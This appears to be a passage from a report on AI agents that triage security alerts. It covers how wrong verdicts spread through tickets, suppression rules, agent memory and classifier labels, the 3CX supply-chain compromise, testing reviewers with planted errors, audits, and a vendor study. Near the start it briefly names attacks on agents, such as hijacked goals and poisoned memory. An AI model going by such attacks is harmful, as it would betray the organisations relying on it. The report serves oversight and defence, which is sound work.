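The exclusion is less clear for an agent that can act. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid as outside the high-risk category, but the system it describes only alerts staff and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. The example doesn't cover an agent that could disconnect that equipment. It also comes from draft guidelines, which Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Act Update* as influential but not strictly binding. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system outside the critical-infrastructure category could still be high-risk by another route.

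Guidance written for agents deals more directly with their powers. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a list of the top ten risks for AI agents. According to Trent's summary, it includes hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. Most of these risks involve attackers or faulty systems, but limiting an agent's powers would also reduce the damage from an honest mistake.

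Trent also reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its international partners advise organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, avoid giving them broad access to critical systems, and manage them within existing security arrangements. Microsoft tells customers who use its security agents to review an agent's reasoning before acting on it and not to give the agent irreversible work.

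Industrial systems have had comparable rules for longer, because a wrong action can stop a machine or trip a safety device. Koutidis and colleagues cite a standard from NIST, the US standards agency, that restricts automated containment in industrial control systems to actions operators have vetted. A SOC could adopt the same rule for its payment server before a law requires it.

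## Recording verdicts and reusing them

After an analyst approves a verdict, other people and programs may rely on it. An agent may look up the ticket when a similar alert arrives, or store the verdict in its memory as a general lesson. An engineer may turn the verdict into a suppression rule, and a developer may use it as a label to train the next classifier. This saves work if the verdict is right, but a wrong verdict spreads the same way, usually without the doubts and evidence that would let somebody question it.

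### Four hundred closures from one decision

Suppose an alert fires because a file server sent a large amount of data to a cloud-storage service at 1:30 a.m. An intruder is stealing the company's files, but the agent finds that the company runs a nightly backup to the same service at about that time, and returns the verdict "benign, scheduled backup". It notes that it hasn't checked whether the receiving account belongs to the company. The analyst approves the verdict anyway, and an engineer writes a rule that closes all alerts about night-time transfers from file servers to that service.

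The rule closes 40 alerts a week. Most really are backups, but five come from the intruder. After ten weeks, the record contains 400 consistent closures, 50 of which were thefts.

Nobody checked any of the 400 alerts, but anyone who searches the record will find this history reassuring. If analysts had checked them all and found no attacks, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.75% of such alerts were attacks. Without those checks, if verdicts like the first one are wrong 10% of the time, the first one still has a 10% chance of being wrong after ten weeks.

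The closures can also outweigh a correction. In the eleventh week, an analyst investigates one of the transfers and discovers that the account isn't the company's. A program that counts records will count one attack among some 400 closures and estimate the chance of an attack at about 0.25%. If it counted decisions instead, it would have one unchecked verdict and one careful investigation that contradicts it.

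Each route leaves out different information.

| Route | What the SOC reuses | What usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Past ticket | "Benign, scheduled backup" | That nobody checked the account |
| Suppression rule | A pattern to match | Which case justified the rule, and often any evidence about later alerts |
| Agent's memory | "Night transfers to this service are backups" | Who decided this, when, and how many notes repeat the same decision |
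| Training label | "Benign" | Everything except the answer |

### Past tickets as precedent

Agents now look up old tickets, as analysts always have. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, describes a triage workflow that collects an alert's "prior resolution history" along with related alerts. The workflow can also close alerts automatically, but only if the customer turns this on and sets a confidence threshold. In the backup example, the history would be hundreds of closures, and a model could easily take them as grounds for high confidence.

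A ticket marked "false positive" may mean only that an enquiry ended. In *False positive EDR System Alert*, an undated thread on the support forum of the software company 3CX, a customer's security product had flagged 3CX's desktop app. Support staff asked for more information, then marked the case "false positive" because they had received no updates and no similar reports. They also told the customer to keep asking the security vendor for an explanation. A program that reads only the label can't detect that the question was still open.

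The university SOC's analysts created similar records when they deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty from 26 tickets. Okumura points out that a causal claim based on too little evidence can keep influencing an organisation's decisions without anyone testing it.

Zane built a triage agent for a thesis and gave it a knowledge base of false positives. Zane lists the knowledge base's limited awareness of context as one of the system's weaknesses. A transfer that is normal for the backup server may be theft if it comes from the payroll server. There is little direct evidence on how often old tickets mislead agents in a SOC, so the concern is based mostly on research into agents' memory.

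### Suppression rules

A suppression rule can prevent the logging of evidence that would show the rule was wrong. SonicWall's *CrowdStrike (CS): Exclusions* describes several kinds of exclusion for CrowdStrike's security software, including one that stops a single type of detection. Another, for trusted file locations, also stops the software from logging most events there, and the guide warns that attacks involving those files "will not be recorded, detected, or prevented". If a SOC later learns that such an exclusion was a mistake, it may have no logs to search.

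Other exclusions hide alerts and also remove protection. Guardz tells customers to confirm that a detection is a false positive before they exclude a location from SentinelOne, because SentinelOne won't deal with real threats there.

Rules can also outlast anyone's knowledge of why they exist. In Maxh's *Harmony Endpoint Exclusion for "Explorer.exe"*, a thread on a forum run by the security company Check Point, a customer reviewing old exclusions asked whether one for explorer.exe, the program behind the Windows desktop, was still needed. The customer noted that a support document from 2020 mentioned it. An administrator replied, "I assume it's still necessary", and advised confirming this with technical support. The exclusion may well have been necessary, but even this unusually careful customer couldn't tell from the rule itself.

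### An agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks and search them when they start a new one. The experiments on this practice were done outside security, but they measure closely related errors.

*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps reusing an outdated claim, using three conditions. In the first, the agent stored the claim once. In the second, it also looked the claim up six times. In the third, it also wrote a new note derived from the claim after each lookup. All the agents then received the same verified correction.

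Looking the claim up had almost no effect. Writing new notes filled the agent's search results with versions of the old claim, which crowded out the correction and led some agents to give the old answer again. After the agents stopped writing notes, the old claim stayed nearly as prominent through 30 more lookups. In the backup example, every new ticket that cites the old ones adds another such note.

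Li and colleagues then grouped notes by their original source, gave the model only one note from each group, and excluded notes that a verified correction had replaced. A last step checked the answer against the verified evidence. Across 190 questions and four memory systems, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The old notes stayed in storage, so people could still trace what had happened. This is good evidence for recording where claims come from, but the agents in the experiment had a verified correction to use, which a SOC that has never investigated its mistake would not have.

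*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an error in memory can do harm. An error propagates when an agent retrieves it and acts on it. It reproduces when the agent's resulting behaviour shapes a new lesson that also contains the error. An agent that closes an alert because of the old backup ticket propagates the error. If it then records that "transfers to this service are safe", it reproduces the error, and withdrawing the original ticket won't remove the new lesson.

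Rewriting can also make a guess look like a fact. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive as a model repeatedly rewrites its own memory. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a model summarised somebody's plans as something they were already doing. A SOC's agent could similarly shorten "probably a backup, account not checked" to "backup".

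*Memory Is a Derivation* also found that three models' failure rates rose by 84 to 93 percentage points when they received a distorted memory in place of a correct one. The increase is so large partly because the researchers gave the models the memory directly. Removing a valid memory that a question depended on was at least as harmful, raising failure rates by 93 to 99.5 points, so a SOC can't solve the problem by having its agents discard all their memories.

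An agent can draw bad lessons even from correct experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without memory. The model repeatedly condensed its experience of such puzzles into lessons, with the correct solutions available at each step, and its accuracy fell sharply when it used those lessons. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), which tested a driving agent among others, concludes that some wrong records are often inevitable even when people inspect the agent's work.

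### Labels for the next classifier

Developers have long trained triage software on analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of agents for triage, describes this as the classical way to automate the task. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe in detail one such system at Sophos, a company that runs a SOC for other organisations. AACT is a conventional classifier and does not use a language model.

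AACT predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert. It relies mainly on how analysts recently handled alerts about the same kind of behaviour or, within one customer's network, about the same account or machine. If the predicted chance is low enough, AACT can close the alert before an analyst sees it. Over six months, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

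That is a large saving, and learning from precedent can also help catch attacks. If an analyst finds that an intruder has taken over an account, AACT can raise the priority of later alerts about that account without being retrained.

AACT's weakness is in its labels. The researchers developed it on 1.2 million alerts, of which analysts had placed 13% in an investigation. Sophos labels the rest benign immediately. But its analysts mainly decide whether an alert is significant enough to investigate, so "benign" can mean either that somebody established a harmless cause or only that the alert didn't look worth pursuing. A classifier trained on these labels can match the analysts perfectly and still repeat their mistakes. For example, if analysts habitually mistook data theft for backups, AACT would learn to label that theft benign.

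When an analyst acts on an alert, AACT updates its statistics on similar alerts. Alerts that AACT closes never reach an analyst, so they add no new human judgement. If developers counted these closures as further evidence, they would make the problem worse, because AACT's own decisions would increase its confidence.

Research on models trained on their own output offers a partial comparison. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that rare material disappeared first as the models degraded. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that year that models avoided this collapse if developers added the generated text to the original human data instead of replacing that data. These experiments involved generated text, whereas a SOC's alerts are real and only the labels are recycled. But attacks are the rare cases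 in a SOC, and independently checked verdicts could serve the same purpose as the original human text, so developers should not let automatic closures replace them.

### The 3CX compromise of March 2023

People made this kind of mistake on a large scale before AI agents were common in SOCs. More than 600,000 organisations use 3CX's app for calls and video meetings. According to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, hackers working for North Korea reached two servers on which 3CX built and signed the app, and added a backdoor. The infected updates therefore carried 3CX's genuine digital signature, which shows who published a program but not whether it is safe.

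SentinelOne (2023) reports that on 22 March its software began detecting suspicious behaviour in the 3CX app much more often, and that it quarantined the infected installers by default. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was seeing these alerts. Goodin (2023) quotes the thread in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*. Other customers reported the same alerts, soon decided that SentinelOne was at fault, and created exceptions so the app could run.

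On 28 March, one customer wrote that they had applied the same "fixes" but "do not like defaulting to trust". A member of 3CX's support team then joined the discussion for the first time and told customers to contact SentinelOne. When a customer suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne itself, the support worker replied that there were hundreds if not thousands of antivirus products and that "it's not exactly our place to comment on it". CrowdStrike and other security companies revealed the attack the next day.

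3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, gave two accounts of what the company did that week. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea said that security products flagged such apps quite often and "we didn't take it that seriously". The company uploaded its app to VirusTotal, where none of the antivirus engines found anything, and did not investigate further. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes an email in which Galea denies ignoring the alerts and adds that 3CX checked again a few days later, with the same result.

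3CX scanned the app's file with antivirus engines, which can easily miss new malware. SentinelOne had flagged what the app did when it ran, so a file scan was the wrong test. The second scan repeated the first and added little evidence.

3CX and many of its customers therefore mistook correct alerts for false alarms for seven days, from 22 to 29 March. The Stack's *What CISOs need to know about the “3CX” software supply chain attacks* (2023) dates the first known attempt to infect a customer to 8 March, two weeks before this period began.

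Several sources confirm that customers added exclusions, though none gives a number. Besides the forum posts, Fortinet writes that many organisations set "poorly scoped exceptions", and ReversingLabs says that companies managing security for others also approved the app. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that some of the company's customers overrode its software's block on the app. All three companies sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in the story.

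The customers' reasoning had some basis. Fortinet found that its own product raises a harmless alert when somebody installs the app, whether the copy is clean or infected, and says that an exception for that one rule is safe. A broad exception for the whole app is far more dangerous. The malware waited seven days after installation before fetching its final component. A customer who made a broad exception and saw nothing go wrong for several days might have taken this as confirmation that the exception was safe, even though it would let the final component run.

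3CX said most of the affected systems had only dormant files, and the attackers seem to have pursued a few targets.

People, not an AI agent, triaged these alerts, and SentinelOne's alert was correct. They dismissed it, which was disuse of automation, and accepted VirusTotal's clean result as proof, which was closer to automation bias, and each error reinforced the other.

Palo Alto Networks concludes that organisations were better off trusting its software, which it describes as AI. That is true of this attack, but the block also stopped one customer's call centre from handling calls for a day, and the company's own researchers took almost a day to work out what the software had detected. Never overriding such blocks would be very disruptive if most of them were mistaken.

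*Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the case to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. An agent investigating the 3CX alerts that week would have found a valid signature, a clean scan and many forum users calling the alert false, and it might well have reached the same verdict more quickly.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge 3CX's customers harshly. In the same week as the 3CX incident, a Microsoft security product wrongly flagged legitimate web addresses. In a SANS newsletter, Johannes Ullrich asked readers who had been critical in the 3CX case how they had decided that Microsoft's alerts were false.

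### How skipped checks become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals, and the design did not allow for such damage. After each case they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and approved further flights. As flights kept returning safely, the engineers came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan stresses that they mostly followed the rules while their idea of what was acceptable gradually changed.

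This fits what a SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about people gradually skipping reviews. Each time a skipped review causes no visible trouble, skipping the next one seems more reasonable. Galea's remark about frequent alerts also fits, because warnings about this kind of app had become ordinary.

The idea fits the suppression rule less well. Vaughan's engineers made a new decision after each damaged seal, whereas the 400 backup closures needed only one decision, which software then repeated, so no culture had to change. The engineers also recovered the boosters and could see the damage. A SOC learns nothing from a wrongly closed alert until somebody discovers the attack, so it can grow more confident without having to explain away any evidence.

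3CX is a mixed example of normalisation. The habit of dismissing alerts probably built up over years, but people at different organisations made the exceptions in only a day or so. Ordinary experience with false alarms explains this about as well as normalisation does.

Analysts could also be skipping reviews because they are overworked, even if their standards haven't changed. A SOC could test for this in a quiet month, when overworked analysts should start reviewing again. Analysts who no longer think reviews are necessary will keep skipping them, and hiring more people won't solve that problem.

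### Safeguards and their costs

The most useful safeguard is to record where each verdict came from. Every closure should list the case it relies on, and every rule should list the ticket and person behind it. Software can then group the 400 closures and count them as one decision, as Li and colleagues did with agents' notes. Their experiment is the best direct evidence for any of these safeguards, and the argument for the others rests more on reasoning.

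Recording a verdict's origin takes little time if software does it when the ticket closes, but reconstructing it for years of old tickets may be impossible. An agent may also lose the origin when it summarises its notes. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a summary preserves who made a claim, and therefore what an agent may use the claim for. It is safer to store the origin in a separate field that the model can't rewrite.

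A SOC should also mark verdicts that nobody has properly reviewed. "Confirmed by investigation", "approved by an analyst" and "closed by a rule" are different kinds of evidence, and developers can't tell them apart if all three are recorded only as "benign". Training only on the more reliable labels, however, leaves less data. If Sophos had trained AACT only on alerts that analysts had placed in an investigation, it would have lost 87% of its data, including most of the harmless examples. A developer could instead keep the unreviewed labels but give them less weight, and count all closures by one rule as a single example.

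Expiry dates limit how long a bad rule can last. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which tested personal assistants, traced 16 of the 25 wrong recommendations it examined to outdated memories that the agent should have forgotten. In the backup example, a 30-day limit would have stopped the rule after about 171 closures, including 21 thefts. A 90-day limit would not have taken effect within the ten weeks.

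Short time limits create more work. If a SOC has 300 rules and each renewal takes ten minutes, a 30-day limit requires about 100 minutes of review a day, and a 90-day limit about 33. Busy analysts may also renew rules without checking them, especially when they see hundreds of closures without a problem. The renewal form should therefore require an answer to the question the first verdict left open, such as who owns the receiving account, and leave out the number of closures.

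An append-only record, which people and agents can add to but not change, keeps the original doubts and shows when somebody withdrew a verdict. AIDA's agents already share a record like this during an investigation. Entries in such a record can still be wrong, and an agent searching it may find a withdrawn verdict before the correction, so the search tool has to show the two together. The record will also contain personal data about employees, which the organisation may have a legal duty to delete eventually.

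When a SOC withdraws a verdict, it should reopen every case that relied on it. At ten minutes each, rechecking the 400 backup closures would take about 67 hours. But the same question is unanswered in all of them, so one search for the receiving account could separate the 50 thefts from the backups in minutes. If nobody had recorded which closures relied on the verdict, the SOC with 3,000 alerts a day would have to find them among the 210,000 alerts from those ten weeks.

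Reopening closures also requires logs. If the SOC deletes them after 30 days, it can recheck only the last 171 or so closures, and it won't learn what the intruder took earlier than that. A SOC should keep the logs behind an automatic closure for at least as long as the rule can run without review. Storing logs costs money, which is another reason to keep rules short-lived. The SOC must also withdraw the lessons an agent wrote from the bad verdict, correct the labels and retrain any classifier that used them. Retraining may be the most expensive step, and the SOC can do it only if it knows which labels went into which classifier.

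## Testing whether errors are still being caught

A SOC can most easily measure how often its agent's closures are right and how often analysts agree with the agent's verdicts. Both rates can be high even when the agent misses a large share of attacks. To find out whether anyone would notice the missed attacks, the SOC has to test its reviewers with known errors and reinvestigate closed alerts.

### A misleading track record

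Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts, 100 of them from attacks, and its agent misses 40.4% of attacks. The best of the five common designs in ALERT-BENCH had that miss rate. The agent would miss about 40 attacks, but it would close nearly all of the 99,900 harmless alerts, so 99.96% of its closures would be correct.

An analyst who reviews 50 of these closures a day will see a missed attack about once every ten weeks. If the analyst accepts 46% of the wrong closures, as analysts did in Microsoft's phishing trial, months will pass between catches.

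Any particular closure is almost certainly correct, as the analyst thinks, but that doesn't show that the agent is good at spotting attacks. There is a 67% chance that 1,000 closures by this agent will contain no missed attack, compared with 97% for an agent that misses only 3.1% of attacks. A perfect run of 1,000 is therefore weak evidence that the SOC has the better agent.

### Three measures of triage

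Three measures together give a much better picture:

- The miss rate is the number of missed attacks divided by the number of attacks.
- The reliability of closures is the number of harmless alerts closed divided by the number of all alerts closed.
- The share escalated is the number of alerts escalated divided by the number of all alerts.

The table shows the results for the 100,000 alerts if AIDA and Direct-Prompt, the simplest design in ALERT-BENCH, missed attacks and raised false alarms at the same rates as they did there.

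| Agent | Miss rate | Reliability of closures | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 100% | 99.90% | 0% |
| Direct-Prompt | 40.4% | 99.96% | 0.16% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 99.997% | 1.3% |
| Escalates everything | 0% | No closures | 100% |

An agent can get a perfect score on the miss rate by escalating every alert, or on the share escalated by closing every alert. The reliability of closures barely differs between a useless agent and a good one. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the design that sent analysts the fewest alerts, 8.5% of the total, missed 54.2% of the attacks.

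AIDA would catch about 37 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, but analysts would have to look at about 1,100 more alerts, or about 30 for each extra attack. Most SOCs would probably accept this tradeoff.

The reliability of closures also depends on the share of alerts that come from attacks, so a figure from one organisation doesn't carry over to another. In ALERT-BENCH, where 18% of alerts came from attacks, Direct-Prompt's closures were right 91.8% of the time. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, the same agent's closures would be right 99.96% of the time, even though it was no better at detecting attacks.

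The miss rate is the most informative of the three and the hardest to measure, since a SOC doesn't have a list of the attacks it missed.

### Why agreement is ambiguous

Many security operations centers could easily track how often analysts accept the agent's verdicts. In this invented example, the acceptance rate rises from 95% to 98% for two reasons. For simplicity, the analyst never overrules a correct verdict.

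| | Verdicts that are wrong | Wrong verdicts the analyst catches | Agreement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | Half | 95% | 5% |
| The agent improves | 4% | Half | 98% | 2% |
| The analyst checks less | 10% | One in five | 98% | 8% |

The agreement rate is the same in both cases, even though errors getting through have fallen by more than half in one and risen by more than half in the other. Review times don't show which case applies either, because analysts may speed up when the agent's reports get clearer or when they stop reading the reports.

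In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono could tell justified from misplaced agreement only because experts had established the right answer for every email.

### Planting errors

A SOC could run its own test with planted errors as follows:

1. A tester who doesn't review verdicts picks past cases that the SOC has fully investigated. The agent's own past mistakes are best, because they come with the reasoning that made them convincing. If there are too few, the tester can change correct verdicts, as Microsoft did, and write reports to match.
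2. The tester includes errors in both directions, with some attacks marked benign and some harmless alerts marked malicious, and mixes them with many correct verdicts.
3. For each case, the SOC randomly chooses which reviewers see the verdict and which investigate without it.
4. The tester records every planted case in a separate system and reveals it as soon as the reviewer has decided. Until then, software prevents the case from triggering containment, creating a suppression rule, or entering an agent's memory or a classifier's training data.

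Without the correct verdicts and the false alarms, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything the agent closed. The group without the verdict shows whether seeing the verdict makes reviewers miss attacks. If reviewers catch 55% of the attacks with the verdict and 80% without it, the verdict is misleading them. If they catch 55% either way, the cases are hard, and better logs or training might help more than changing how the agent presents its work.

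Testing in a separate session is safest, but people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. Planting errors among live alerts gives a more accurate result but carries more risk. A reviewer might wake a colleague at night over a planted attack, or dismiss a real one as probably a test. Staff should therefore know that tests happen and treat every case as real until the tester says otherwise.

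Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 11 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 55%, but the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 74%. If another group catches 16 of 20 without seeing the agent's verdict, the 25-point gap could still be due to chance. If reviewers catch 110 of 200, the interval narrows to between 48% and 62%. Ten analysts who each received two planted errors a week would review 200 in ten weeks.

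### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have tested baggage screeners with false threats for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The UK regulates this method for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, and the EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

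In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to score a screener reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as whether to retrain someone, need at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

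A SOC analyst who is given two planted errors a week would need about a year to reach 100 and two years to reach 214. The exact numbers may differ for alerts, but a SOC should probably use these tests to judge its review process rather than individual analysts.

The test also became less informative as scores rose. In the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images, because most screeners were doing well and their scores differed less. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport had about 1,000 stored images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% of them a year. Few SOCs have that many old attacks, so their analysts might start recognising cases sooner.

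Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with results from about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who scored higher on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images did measure some real detection skill. But scores on planted images were higher overall, so a screener who spots 90% of them will probably spot less than 90% of real threats.

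One possible reason is that some planted images look fake, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found such flaws in about one in six. The effect was small, since they estimate that without the flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. Placing items in uncluttered bags mattered far more. When they left out those items, detection was about 10 percentage points lower. A real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag.

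For a SOC, this suggests that the difficulty of a planted case matters more than its polish. If one obvious log entry contradicts the verdict, reviewers will catch the error and the SOC will overestimate how well they catch harder ones. The tester should include cases like the late-night login, where the contrary evidence takes some effort to find.

Planting threats may also improve detection, which is one reason airports do it. People are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. If 2% of the closures a SOC analyst reviews are planted errors, the analyst will see one a day, compared with one real missed attack every ten weeks. The catch rate then applies to analysts who expect errors, and it may fall if the SOC stops planting them.

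The comparison with airports is limited because the machines that Buser and colleagues studied didn't detect explosives automatically. Screeners had no automated verdict to defer to, so the results concern vigilance more than automation bias. The data also lacked a usable count of false alarms, so some high scorers may just have flagged more bags.

Buser and colleagues still want airports to run covert tests, partly because screeners who only ever see threats as planted images may assume a bag is safe once they know no image was planted. Covert tests also check the rest of the process, including hand searches. In a SOC, the equivalent is a staged attack, in which the organisation's own testers imitate an intruder on real systems. This tests the logs, the detection tools, the agent and the reviewers together.

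### Auditing closed alerts

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that a tester chose. To find mistakes the SOC has actually made, an auditor investigates a sample of closed alerts from scratch, without seeing the original verdicts.

If an audit of 300 randomly sampled closures finds no missed attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, a sample of that size would contain no missed attacks about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among 10,000 closures, that rate would mean 100 missed attacks.

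At a base rate of one in 1,000, 10,000 alerts would include only about ten attacks. An agent that closed every alert unread would have a 74% chance of passing an audit of 300 closures. To show that fewer than 0.04% of closures were missed attacks, the SOC would have to check about 7,500 closures without finding a missed attack, which would take 2,500 hours at 20 minutes each. If auditors recognise only 83% of the missed attacks they check, as analysts without the agent did with those planted in Microsoft's trial, the upper limit on the share of closures that were missed attacks rises from 1% to 1.2% for a sample of 300.

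Random audits are much better at catching a rule that has gone badly wrong. In the nightly backup example, 50 of the 400 closures were thefts, so a random sample of 24 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. A SOC should sample from each suppression rule separately, because a sample of that size drawn from all closures would probably miss a few hundred bad ones among 100,000 others.

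The alternative is to look where mistakes are most likely or most expensive.

| Sample | Main use | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating the error rate for all closures | Rare mistakes, unless the sample is huge |
| Closures after empty searches | Finding attacks that the agent dismissed for lack of evidence | Attacks where the agent found records and misread them |
| New patterns | Stopping a wrong verdict before others copy it | Old mistakes that everyone has come to accept |
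| High-value systems | Finding the most damaging mistakes | An intruder who starts on an ordinary laptop |

Auditing only closures that followed empty searches helps a little. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that 35% of missed attacks followed searches that found no records, as did about 19% of correct closures. If those shares held for the 100,000 alerts, a sample of 300 closures with empty searches would contain 0.22 missed attacks on average, compared with 0.12 in a random sample of the same size, so either audit would usually find none. Selecting closures with several warning signs, such as an empty search about a never-before-seen program on a payment server, may leave a group small enough to check completely.

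A targeted audit can't estimate the overall error rate, because the SOC chose the closures in it for being unusual. If 3 of 100 audited closures turn out to be attacks, it doesn't follow that 3% of all closures are. A SOC that uses both kinds of audit should report the results separately.

Estimating the miss rate takes less work with staged attacks. If testers stage 100 separate attacks that raise alerts and the agent closes 40 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate is 31% to 50%. This would reveal a serious problem that an audit of several hundred closures probably would not. However, the result covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of, so audits are still needed to find the others.

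### Reading a vendor's study

The same questions help in judging vendors' claims. A much-cited example is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of 148 analysts by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Its main findings are that analysts with an AI agent finished investigations 45 to 61% faster and were 22 to 29% more accurate.

Dropzone AI made the agent and, according to its *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, commissioned the study. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says in its press release that Dropzone is a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the content, and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Dropzone AI's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but the promise of "No vendor spin" on its *Beyond the Hype* page is an exaggeration. The page also says that "94% of skeptical SOC analysts" became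 advocates of AI, but the analysts had rated AI in security at 8.3 out of 10 before they started, so few of them can have been very sceptical.

The study randomly assigned analysts to work either with Dropzone or by hand with two standard tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Everyone investigated the same two alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Accuracy meant correctly deciding whether the case needed further action.

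| | Storage alert, with agent | Storage alert, by hand | Login alert, with agent | Login alert, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 58 minutes | 105 minutes | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Accuracy | 97% | 68% | 85% | 63% |

The accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), and Dropzone gives the same figures. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives manual accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. The Alliance's lower figures for manual accuracy match the study's headline, so they are probably the intended ones, but a buyer should ask about the discrepancy.

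If they are right, this is reasonably good evidence that the agent helped people with these two alerts, because random assignment rules out the simplest alternative explanations and the differences are large. It is much weaker evidence about triage, because both alerts had already passed it. Virtualization Review quotes the report as covering cases "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If both findings were malicious, an analyst who agreed with every alarm would have scored 100%, and the study never tested whether anyone would wrongly dismiss a real attack because the agent advised it.

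After noting that the study covered escalated alerts, Dropzone AI reminds readers that its agents also "completely automate Tier 1 triage". The study compared people who had an agent with people who didn't, so it didn't test agents that close alerts alone.

Neither the Alliance's summaries nor Dropzone's pages report how analysts did when the agent was wrong. Without such cases, a study can't measure automation bias, because following the agent always gives the right answer. Virtualization Review argues that the results came from "genuine efficiency rather than overreliance on automation", since both groups were about equally confident. But people can rely too much on an agent without feeling unusually confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since the analysts working by hand were nearly as sure of their answers as those using the agent, despite being wrong about a third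 of the time.

The claim that the agent protects against fatigue is also uncertain. The Alliance scored each investigation against seven steps that experts considered necessary. Scores fell by 29% from the first alert to the second among analysts working by hand, and by 16% among those using the agent. There were only two alerts, so scores could have fallen because the analysts were tired or because the second alert was a different kind of case.

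Vuksan advises buyers to run practical tests before they let an agent close alerts. To run the most important one, a SOC could give the agent alerts from past attacks on its own organization, mixed with ordinary alerts, and count how many of the attack alerts the agent closes. The SOC could then give those wrongly closed alerts to its analysts and count how many of the errors they catch.
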